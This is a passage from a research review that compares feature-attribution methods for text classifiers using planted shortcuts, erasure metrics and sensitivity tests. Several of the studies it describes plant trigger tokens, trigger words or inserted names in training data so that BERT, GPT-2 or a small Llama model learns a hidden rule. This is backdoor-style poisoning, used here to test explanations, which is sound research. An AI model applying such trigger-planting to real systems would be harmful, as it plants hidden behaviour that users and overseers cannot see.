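Each attribution gets two scores, precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the top k tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list you have to go, on average, to find all of them. If an attribution ranks #0 first and "contoken" ninth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 9.

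### Results by method and configuration

Bastings and colleagues used SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. They trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM. The tables show precision on each dataset for the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts. Integrated Gradients used 1,000 steps, and LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text. The gradient methods explained the logit, the model's output before it becomes a probability.

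For the LSTM:

| Method | SST-2: single | SST-2: context | SST-2: pair | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: pair | Comments: single | Comments: context | Comments: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
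| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| LIME, unknown-word marker | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| LIME, deletion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

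For BERT:

| Method | SST-2: single | SST-2: context | SST-2: pair | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: pair | Comments: single | Comments: context | Comments: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
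| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| LIME, unknown-word marker | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
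| LIME, mask token | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The gradient norm is almost perfect for BERT. On every dataset, it has the best possible mean rank, which is 1 for single-token shortcuts and 2 for two-token shortcuts. For the LSTM, it scores about 0.5 on every two-token shortcut, so it typically finds one of the two tokens. Gradient times input does well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged.

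A method that finds a single planted token doesn't always find two. With the LSTM on IMDB, the precision of gradient times input falls from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context. With BERT on the same data, LIME's precision falls from 0.99 to 0.77, and its mean rank worsens from 2 to 97. When LIME misses one of the two tokens, it usually ranks that token very low.

Details that papers often leave out had large effects. With BERT and the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit cut the precision of Integrated Gradients on single tokens in comments from 0.70 to 0.28. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely helped. LIME needed many copies, and on IMDB's ordered pairs with BERT, its precision was 0.44 with 100 copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000.

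The contrast between the norm and the mean of BERT's gradient probably arises because BERT, before its first layer, subtracts from each token's embedding the average of its numbers. Bastings and colleagues do not mention this. Raising all the numbers in an embedding by the same amount therefore has no effect on the output, so the mean of the gradient should be exactly zero. Any other value is rounding error, which tends to be largest for the tokens with the largest gradients but can be positive or negative. That would put the shortcut at the top of some rankings and the bottom of others, which fits its mean rank of 12 in SST-2 sentences. Chan and colleagues used the averaged gradient for one in six of their supposedly faithful attributions. If they measured it at the same point in BERT, those attributions were probably little better than random.

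BERT also rescales each embedding to a standard size, which may explain why Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline has exactly the same precision as gradient times input. Shrinking all the embeddings towards zero doesn't change the output until they are close to zero, so the extra gradients along the path add no information.

All these figures come from one trained copy of each model. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.99 and 0.41, but it could explain smaller gaps.

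### Articles in beer reviews

A planted token is a poor test if the model can classify the text without using it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier image test, whose designers had matched every background to the animal. A model trained on those images could identify the animal without the background, so there was no way to know whether an attribution method should highlight the background.

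They address this by making the original content less informative. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then alter the inputs to match the new labels. In a two-class task, a model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, a model that gets 97% of 1,000 test reviews right must be using the alteration. Bastings and colleagues get a similar effect in their added texts by setting labels without regard to the content.

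Zhou and colleagues also count the absence of a signal as possible evidence. If one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has one at the bottom, a model may use only the top and assign images with no watermark there to the second class. The correct region for every image is therefore the two places combined.

Their text experiments used 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer learned the rule and was over 97% accurate. Since nothing else predicted the label, nearly all the attention should have gone to the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs.

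In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were all changed to one randomly chosen article. The table shows the average share of attention, with standard deviations over 11 runs where published.

| Position of the informative articles | Informative articles | Uninformative articles | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 15.9% ± 25.7 | 5.9% ± 4.0 | 78.2% ± 24.7 |
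| Second half | 12.0% ± 8.4 | about 12.6% | 75.4% ± 16.7 |

The variation between training runs is as informative as the averages. In one run with the informative articles in the first half, attention went only to them, but this did not happen again when Zhou and colleagues retrained the model. All the models were over 97% accurate, so a developer could not have told from accuracy which run had informative attention weights.

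Attention weights apply to words in context, so a high weight on "beer" could reflect the "the" before it. That does not help a user who reads the heat map as a guide to individual words.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two classifiers made up of a selector and a predictor. One trained its selector by reinforcement learning and the other by a smooth approximation to the selection. When every article in the review was informative, both selected almost exactly the right words when allowed 7% to 15% of the text, except that the smooth version tended to pick the first few words at 7%. When only half of the articles were informative, both still selected almost nothing but articles, but the one trained by reinforcement learning often chose uninformative articles and missed informative ones. Its accuracy did not fall, because one informative article is enough for the predictor to classify the review,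 even if the other selected articles are uninformative.

### Using planted models to test metrics

These experiments test attribution methods, but the same models could test the metrics. To measure diagnosticity, Chan and colleagues had to assume that real methods beat random scores. With a model that has a planted shortcut, researchers could pick texts on which one method ranks the shortcut first and another misses it, then check which attribution the metric scores higher. This would be a much harder test than using random scores, because both attributions would come from real methods and have realistic errors. A metric that often scored the wrong attribution higher would be suspect, at least on such models.

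Nobody seems to have run this comparison for the common metrics on text classifiers. Zhou and Shah came close when they planted words to test their beam search, but the search optimises one combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so their test cannot show which metrics work. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues recommended calibrating new metrics against a known answer first.

The choice of texts would affect the scores. Suppose a model has learned that #0 means "negative" and gives "a charming film #0" a 0.99 probability of being negative. Without #0, the probability might drop to 0.05, so an attribution that ranks #0 first would have a comprehensiveness of 0.94. For "a dull film #0", the probability might drop only from 0.99 to 0.95, because "dull" also supports the negative label. The same correct attribution would then score 0.04. Using texts whose content contradicts the shortcut avoids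 this problem.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency should score rankings differently when the shortcut is an ordered pair of tokens. Deleting either token breaks the rule, and deleting the other as well changes little, so comprehensiveness would be almost the same for a ranking with both tokens at the top as for one with a single token at the top and the other at the bottom. If the model can handle an input of only those two tokens, sufficiency should be better for the first ranking, because the rule works only when both tokens remain.

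Planted models would also be an easier test for comprehensiveness, because removing the shortcut leaves an ordinary review like those the model saw in training. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists this reduced mismatch with the training data among the advantages of synthetic data. Comprehensiveness could therefore pass on planted models and still fail on ordinary ones, where removing the important words leaves gaps, so failing the planted test would be more informative than passing it.

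The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, which tests language models that answer questions. It gave models a passage that contradicted what they had learned, such as one placing a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage. Integrated Gradients and attention weights barely distinguished those cases from answers given from memory, although both had scored high on faithfulness metrics. This suggests that the metrics are unreliable.

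In the same paper, however, deleting one token at a time and a new method based on selected attention heads both matched the known answers better. The researchers take this as support for a link between faithfulness scores and usefulness. They did not measure how often a metric preferred the more accurate of two attributions, so the paper does not settle whether that link exists.

### Ground truth in the data and in the model

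A model does not always learn a rule that is known to hold in its training data. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the gendered words differ between versions, so they count as the correct explanation. The score is the share of the total attribution that falls on those words.

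One version of the dataset changes all gendered words, and the other changes only those that refer to the sentence's subject. In the second version, most methods gave the changed words less than a quarter of the attribution. Integrated Gradients did best on all the BERT models, unlike in the tests by Bastings and colleagues. But no method on those models matched a baseline that scored words by their covariance with the labels, without using the classifier.

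That baseline ignores the model, so it can be faithful to it only by luck. Its success shows that the benchmark rewards attributions for finding the words that predict the label. Wilming and colleagues intend this, since they regard faithfulness metrics as misleading and want explanations to highlight only words with a statistical link to the label. But when only the subject's words change, the classifier has to work out which person is the subject, and it may properly use other words to do so. A faithful attribution would include those words and score lower as a result.

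*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly criticizes tests on tabular data, where researchers define the right answer without looking at the model. The accuracy checks by Bastings and colleagues partly answer this criticism, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends their protocol because human annotations cannot show what a model relies on.

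The results also depend on how reliably the model follows the rule. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. One version followed the rule more reliably than the other. They then measured the share of the attribution on the trigger word.

| Method | Less reliable model | More reliable model |
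|---|---|---|
| Deleting one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order on both models, but scores on the less reliable one are close to zero. Someone who skipped the reliance check might have blamed the methods for the low scores. This model generates text rather than classifying it. Also, a rule triggered by a single word suits a method that deletes single words.

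Tests with known answers can also catch programming errors. Lee and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on an artificial classifier with irrelevant inputs and found that it gave those inputs high scores. They traced the fault to a normalisation step in a popular software library, and correcting that step reduced the error to zero.

### From planted shortcuts to ordinary classifiers

Bastings and colleagues intend their protocol for a limited case, in which a developer suspects that a classifier has learned a simple rule and wants to know which attribution method would expose it. The developer can plant a rule of that type in the classifier's own dataset, train the same kind of model, and choose the method that finds the planted rule. Mixing planted and real texts keeps the test closer to practice than an artificial dataset or a hand-built network would. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient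 norm for BERT and simple combinations of tokens.

This argument works well for finding shortcuts, but it does not extend easily to ordinary predictions. In a typical film review, a dozen words may each change the probability a little, some in opposite directions. The planted tests don't include such cases, and several methods have trouble even when the rule involves two tokens instead of one. A method could also do well because the planted token is unusual, since a token that decides the label by itself should have a much larger gradient norm than one mild adjective among many.

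The right answer also becomes less definite once other words carry information. Zhou and colleagues worked this out for Shapley values, treating the planted features as one player and everything else as another. For a perfectly accurate model, the planted features' share of the total is at least

1.5 − r,

where r is again the probability of keeping the original label. At r = 0.5 the share must be 1. At r = 0.8 anything from 0.7 to 1 is acceptable, and at r = 1 anything from 0.5 to 1, depending on how much the model uses the original content. A test on realistic data can therefore reject only attributions that fall outside a wide range.

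In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) object that earlier tests with planted shortcuts covered only extreme cases, and they built a milder one. They inserted one actor's name into some positive IMDB reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 as a classifier. With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the actor associated with negative reviews into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the actor associated with the opposite label. When each name appeared in 0.1% of reviews and the actor matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 points.

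Here the name changes only some predictions, so it isn't necessarily the most important word in every review. Eshuijs and colleagues instead tested whether a method scores the planted name higher than a random name in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. A new method that traces the output of selected attention heads back to the tokens did about as well as LIME on one measure of separation and better on another. The new method needs one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. A name is a more realistic shortcut than an invented token, but it is still a single, compact kind of evidence.

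Using naturally occurring shortcuts instead of planted ones would make the tested models more like ordinary models. *UNMASK* (2026) screens for such shortcuts by examining training texts that contain a cue but have a label that contradicts it. If "superb" usually accompanies positive labels, one can measure how often the model misclassifies negative reviews containing the word, and compare that with the rate for reviews without it. A significantly higher rate suggests that the model relies on "superb". The screen works on groups of texts, so it cannot establish how important the word was in any one review. Other words that often appear alongside "superb" could also produce the same difference. Researchers would still need to change the word in individual reviews before using the shortcut to judge an attribution or a metric.

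## Which attribution methods the studies find most faithful

Researchers disagree about which attribution method is most faithful. In planted-shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues, the gradient norm found the planted tokens in BERT almost every time. But when Zhou and Shah measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, it ranked below every other real method they tried. Some of these conflicts come from the metrics, and others arise because two papers used the same name for different procedures.

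### An early comparison that favoured gradients

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) tested attribution methods on five trained copies each of BERT, a CNN and an LSTM. It used three datasets: e-SNLI (SNLI with human marks on the words that justify each label), film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral.

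To measure faithfulness, they masked the top-scored 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, recorded the model's F1 score at each level, and took the area under the curve. Lower is better, because F1 should fall early if the top-scored tokens matter. (The formula in the paper gives the area of the drop, for which higher would be better, but in the published scores lower is better.) Unlike comprehensiveness, this measure depends on the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg had advised against.

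Three of the methods use gradients: the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through ReLU units. Atanasova and colleagues combined the embedding dimensions in two ways, by their mean and by their norm. The other methods are LIME, word omission, and Shapley sampling, which averages a word's effect as words are added in random orders.

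| Method | BERT: e-SNLI | BERT: films | BERT: tweets | CNN: e-SNLI | CNN: films | CNN: tweets | LSTM: e-SNLI | LSTM: films | LSTM: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, mean | 38.0 | 49.3 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 49.6 | 35.7 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Gradient, norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 | 34.2 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 37.2 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 47.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 | 49.5 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
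| Gradient times input, norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 31.6 | 49.2 | 35.9 | 38.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 53.4 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 67.0 | 44.9 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 43.7 |
| Guided backpropagation, norm | 38.0 | 49.5 | 39.3 | 34.2 | 49.8 | 35.6 | 38.2 | 35.9 | 37.2 |
| Word omission | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 | 54.3 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 54.7 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 | 51.1 | 44.1 | 54.0 |
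| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |

Random scores got 56.1 on e-SNLI, 49.3 on the film reviews and 56.5 on the tweets. The paper gives one set of random figures for all three models, even though BERT had an F1 score of 0.856 on the intact film reviews and the LSTM only 0.567. Comparisons with random scores are therefore rough, including the one that suggests the best gradient methods do no better than random scores on film reviews for BERT and the CNN.

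Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the most faithful, and that LIME, word omission and Shapley sampling are considerably less faithful. They also rank gradient methods highest overall, but that ranking averages faithfulness with four other properties, including agreement with human marks, which measures plausibility.

The table supports a slightly different conclusion. The same four methods score best in every column: the mean and norm versions of the plain gradient, and the norm versions of gradient times input and guided backpropagation. The mean versions of the last two do about as badly as the methods that delete words. A norm is never negative, so the best methods all seem to ignore whether a word counts for or against the class.

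The mean version of the plain gradient looks like an exception, probably because it averaged absolute values. BERT does not use ReLUs, so guided backpropagation should give it the same gradients as the plain method. As expected, the norm versions of the two methods both score 38.0 on e-SNLI. The mean versions score 38.0 and 53.4, so the averaging must have differed.

The large benefit of ignoring the sign is surprising, because masking the words that support the correct class should lower F1 fastest. Word omission should do especially well because it resembles the test, but with BERT on e-SNLI it barely beat random scores. Atanasova and colleagues do not explain this. One possibility is that the software treated positive and negative scores inconsistently.

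### Two criteria that keep every word

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, added two criteria that do not remove words. The first, sensitivity, measures how far the embeddings of the top-scored tokens have to move before the predicted class changes. For a set r of top-scored tokens, it is

ε(r) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(e + δ) ≠ y,

where e contains the embeddings of the whole text, f gives the predicted class, y is the original prediction, and δ is a change that affects only the tokens in r. If a small shift in "charming" flips a prediction but only a large shift in "film" does, an attribution that ranks "charming" first gets the better (lower) score.

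Nobody can compute the exact minimum for a large network, so Yin and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack moves the embeddings in small steps, each chosen to lower the predicted class's score, and keeps them within a set distance of the original. They then search for the shortest distance at which the attack succeeds. They repeat this for the top 10% to 50% of tokens and combine the results into one area.

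The second criterion, stability, tests whether similar texts get similar attributions. A search replaces up to four words with synonyms, choosing the replacements that change the attribution's ranking most. The predicted class's probability may change by at most 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for the LSTM. The score is the rank correlation between the old and new attributions, so a higher score means more stable attributions.

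Yin and colleagues also designed new attribution methods. The most successful, VaPGD, runs 50 steps of a PGD attack on the whole text and scores each token by how far the attack moves its embedding. With a single step, this score would be the gradient norm.

The tests used 200 texts from each of three datasets (SST-2, Yelp reviews and AG News), and the results are averages over three training runs. The table shows the SST-2 results and omits two of the new methods.

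| Method | BERT: comp. | BERT: suff. | BERT: sensitivity | BERT: stability | LSTM: comp. | LSTM: suff. | LSTM: sensitivity | LSTM: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 | 0.162 | 0.291 | 5.394 | −0.316 |
| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 | 0.196 | 0.256 | 3.448 | 0.860 |
| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0.814 | 0.336 | 0.520 | 0.036 | 4.327 | 0.692 |
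| Word omission | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.655 | 0.604 | 0.595 | −0.006 | 4.436 | 0.756 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.208 | 0.626 | 0.458 | 0.609 | −0.001 | 4.367 | 0.563 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.286 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.606 | −0.007 | 4.500 | 0.767 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.367 | 0.820 | 0.351 | 0.538 | 0.024 | 4.404 | 0.669 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.853 | 0.229 | 0.214 | 3.420 | 0.875 |

With the LSTM, the gradient norm is the worst real method on comprehensiveness but second only to VaPGD on both new criteria. Integrated Gradients ranks second on comprehensiveness and last among the real methods on sensitivity. Yin and colleagues advise users to choose a method based on the notion of faithfulness that suits their purpose.

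VaPGD does best on sensitivity, but this result is circular because the method and the metric both use PGD. Word omission has the same problem on erasure metrics. The more useful result is that the gradient norm, a much simpler method that contains no attack, does almost as well as VaPGD.

The stability scores are harder to interpret. Ju and colleagues' objection to such tests still applies, since a model can reach almost the same probability from different words. The synonyms are also inexact, and in one published example "billion" became "trillion". In two examples for BERT, the probability changed by 0.12 and 0.15, more than the stated limit.

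Random noise in a method also lowers its stability score. Random scores get a negative correlation because the search keeps whichever new ranking differs most from the old one. LIME draws random samples, and Yin and colleagues used at most 800 per text. On the Yelp reviews, which average 120 tokens, LIME had the best comprehensiveness of any method with BERT (0.511) but a stability of 0.002. Some of that instability may be sampling noise that more samples would reduce.

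### Tests on larger language models

In recent comparisons on larger models, the method that scores best is often one the same paper introduces. *Contrast-CAT* reports better erasure scores for its method than for five others on models from BERT to Llama-2. Those five all use attention weights or internal activations, so the result does not show how the new method compares with LIME or the gradient norm.

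*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five attribution methods on Tev1-0.8B, a decision model, with 100 texts per comparison. The methods that estimate Shapley values from many combinations of missing words did better than word omission. On a multiple-choice version of e-SNLI, the paper's own method, S1-SHAP, scored 0.664 on comprehensiveness, and the standard method, KernelSHAP, scored 0.658.

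Across four models, the difference between S1-SHAP and KernelSHAP was statistically significant on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), but not on raw probability. Log-odds magnify changes near 0 and 1, so a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is as large in log-odds as a fall from 0.91 to 0.50. This gives much more weight to words that make a nearly certain prediction slightly less certain.

The ranking was different in the trigger-word test by Lee and colleagues, where deleting one token at a time came first and KernelSHAP did poorly. Both rankings make sense if one word determines the prediction in the trigger test while several words contribute to it in ordinary texts. Trying many combinations of words helps only when several words matter, and with few samples it adds noise. Lee and colleagues ran sampled Shapley values on only 100 texts because the method took about ten times as long as the others.

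### The verdicts side by side

| Study | Test | Models | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | Masking curve | BERT, CNN, LSTM | Plain gradient; norm of gradient times input | Varies among the signed methods |
| Yin and colleagues | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | BERT, LSTM | BERT: LIME, word omission. LSTM: mostly Integrated Gradients | BERT: gradient times input. LSTM: gradient norm |
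| Yin and colleagues | Sensitivity, stability | BERT, LSTM | VaPGD, gradient norm | Sensitivity: varies. Stability: usually LIME |
| Bastings and colleagues | Planted shortcuts | BERT, LSTM | BERT: gradient norm. LSTM: Integrated Gradients, LIME | Averaged gradient; for BERT, also gradient times input |
| Madsen and colleagues | Retraining (Recursive ROAR) | RoBERTa, LSTM | RoBERTa: gradient on 5 of 8 datasets. LSTM: attention on 5 of 8 | Integrated Gradients on all three bAbI tasks |
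| Madsen and colleagues | Masking, with models trained for it | RoBERTa | Beam search, word omission | Signed gradient times input |
| Edin and colleagues | Normalised comprehensiveness | BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 | DecompX, on Yelp reviews | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Planted trigger word | Llama | Deleting one token at a time | Integrated Gradients |
| *Contrast-CAT* | Erasure in order of relevance | BERT to Llama-2 | Contrast-CAT | – |
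| *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Tev1-0.8B | S1-SHAP, KernelSHAP | Word omission |

The most widely repeated finding is that gradient times input, in its usual form, works badly on BERT and related models. In Yin and colleagues' tests on AG News, its comprehensiveness with BERT was 0.081, compared with 0.039 for random scores and 0.461 for LIME. It missed more than half of the planted tokens in most of Bastings and colleagues' tests. In the retraining experiments on RoBERTa, it scored below the plain gradient on all eight datasets.

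The rescaling step in BERT may explain why gradient times input does poorly there. Stretching a token's vector does not change the output, so the gradient has no component in the vector's direction, and the products of their entries sum to zero. In practice the sum is not exactly zero, because BERT adds position information to the embedding before rescaling and most software multiplies the gradient by the word's part alone. The LSTM in these tests has no such step, and gradient times input works much better on it. Yin and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that positive and negative products cancel out. The norm version in the first table avoids this cancellation, which fits its good scores.

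The gradient norm does well for BERT and RoBERTa in several unrelated test designs, including planted shortcuts, retraining and sensitivity. It does not do well on comprehensiveness, and its success does not carry over to LSTMs. LIME shows nearly the reverse pattern, repeatedly doing well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency with BERT-type models, including in ERASER and in the tests by Hase and colleagues. It also finds single planted tokens, but does less well on two-token shortcuts and stability.

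Integrated Gradients' ranking varies across datasets. It was the best of three methods for RoBERTa on IMDB, SNLI and SST in the retraining tests, and the worst on all the bAbI tasks. Lee and colleagues repeat a general concern that the method's straight path from the baseline to the input passes through embeddings that correspond to no word, where a model's gradients may mean little.

DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through all the layers of a transformer, came first on the Yelp reviews. This result deserves some weight because Edin and colleagues did not invent the method, and their test should have favoured LIME, KernelSHAP and word omission. Those methods delete words using the mask token, which the metric also uses, while DecompX masks nothing.

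Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence of faithfulness than agreement between tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a language model, not tokens. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method gave the same results with a linear classifier. But when the researchers changed each feature directly and measured the effect, the importance scores correlated at only 0.256 with the size of the effects. The signs of the scores gave almost no information about the direction of the effects.

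### How the metric affects the order

Gradients measure the effect of a tiny shift in a word's embedding, while erasure removes the whole word. The gradient norm's rise on the sensitivity test is therefore unsurprising, as that test looks for the shortest shift that flips the prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* criticizes gradient methods for measuring a smaller change than the one people want to know about, and methods that delete words for relying on inputs unlike the training data.

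Whether a method's scores have a sign also affects its results. Yin and colleagues discuss a positive prediction for a text that contains "hate". Deleting the word hardly lowers the probability of "positive", so ranking it highly doesn't improve comprehensiveness. Ranking it highly does improve the result on sensitivity, because changing it to a stronger negative word might flip the prediction. The gradient norm has no sign and ranks such words highly, so it does better on sensitivity and worse on comprehensiveness.

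Madsen and colleagues measured how much the sign of an attribution matters by scoring each method with signed and then absolute values on their models trained with masked text. The table gives the area between the random curve and the method's curve, in percentage points, without dividing by the supposed maximum.

| Method | SST-2: signed | SST-2: absolute | bAbI, two facts: signed | bAbI, two facts: absolute |
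|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | – | 12.2 | – | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Word omission | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | – | 41.1 | – |

On SST-2, word omission scores far above the gradient norm when its signs are kept, but only 4.4 points above when they are removed. On the bAbI stories, the two methods are equal without the signs. Much of word omission's lead therefore comes from separating words that support the class from words that count against it, and rather little comes from better estimates of how much each word matters. Madsen and colleagues leave readers to decide whether comparing signed with unsigned methods is fair. The comparison is fair for a user who wants to know which words supported a prediction, because the gradient norm does not show this.

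### Replacement tokens

The choice of replacement for removed words can change the scores without changing how the methods rank. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, using a mask token lowered S1-SHAP's comprehensiveness on e-SNLI from 0.664 to 0.598 and KernelSHAP's from 0.658 to 0.584, but both still scored better than word omission. However, Ju and colleagues found that leave-one-out and Marg swapped ranks when the test replaced words instead of deleting them, so rankings of closely matched methods are less reliable.

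The choice of replacement token also affects methods that delete words to compute their scores. In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, LIME usually did better with the unknown-word marker than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the marker appeared in the data used to train BERT on the task and the mask token did not.

A method benefits most when it replaces words in the same way as the metric. Yin and colleagues set embeddings to zero in LIME and word omission but used padding tokens in the erasure test, so the match was imperfect. The masked-training experiments used mask tokens for both, so they favoured word omission more, even apart from how well the models handled masks.

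### Models, tasks and training runs

The ranking of the methods in the retraining tests depended on the model and the task, so Madsen and colleagues concluded that they could not make a general recommendation to practitioners. Each team would have to test the methods on its own model and data.

In the bAbI stories, one to three facts determine the answer, while a film review may contain many words that indicate the same sentiment. This difference should matter, because a method that is good at finding a few decisive facts may divide credit badly among many words. The retraining study did not isolate the effect of this difference, though, and its datasets also differ in length, vocabulary and model accuracy.

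*Explanation Bias is a Product* adds another source of variation, the random seed used in training. It tests whether attributions systematically favour certain words or positions in artificial and natural texts. The method, the type of model and the seed could all contribute to such a bias, and the method whose attributions differed most from the others was also the most biased. In BERT, the position bias appeared mostly towards the end of the text. Researchers who compare methods on a single trained copy of a model could mistake such a bias for a general property of the method.

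### One name, several procedures

For Integrated Gradients, Yin and colleagues used a zero baseline and 50 steps, while Edin and colleagues used the mask token as the baseline. The choice of baseline can affect results more than the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues planted a single token in IMDB reviews, the precision of Integrated Gradients with BERT ranged from 0.28 to 0.99 depending on the baseline.

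In the same tests, the number of altered texts that LIME samples also mattered. Yin and colleagues chose between 100 and 800 samples based on performance on 50 development texts, so their LIME may have been weaker than the one Bastings and colleagues tested with 3,000.

Attribution methods differ even in their sign conventions. Bastings and colleagues had to reverse the word rankings from some methods so that high scores always meant support for the prediction. A team that missed this step could rank the most important words last.

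In the results of Atanasova and colleagues, averaging the gradient did as well as taking its norm, probably because they averaged absolute values. Pezeshkpour and colleagues later cited that paper when they chose the mean for their search for shortcuts in SST-2, and their gradient methods found a single planted token only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to using the mean, which also did far worse than the norm in their own tests on BERT.
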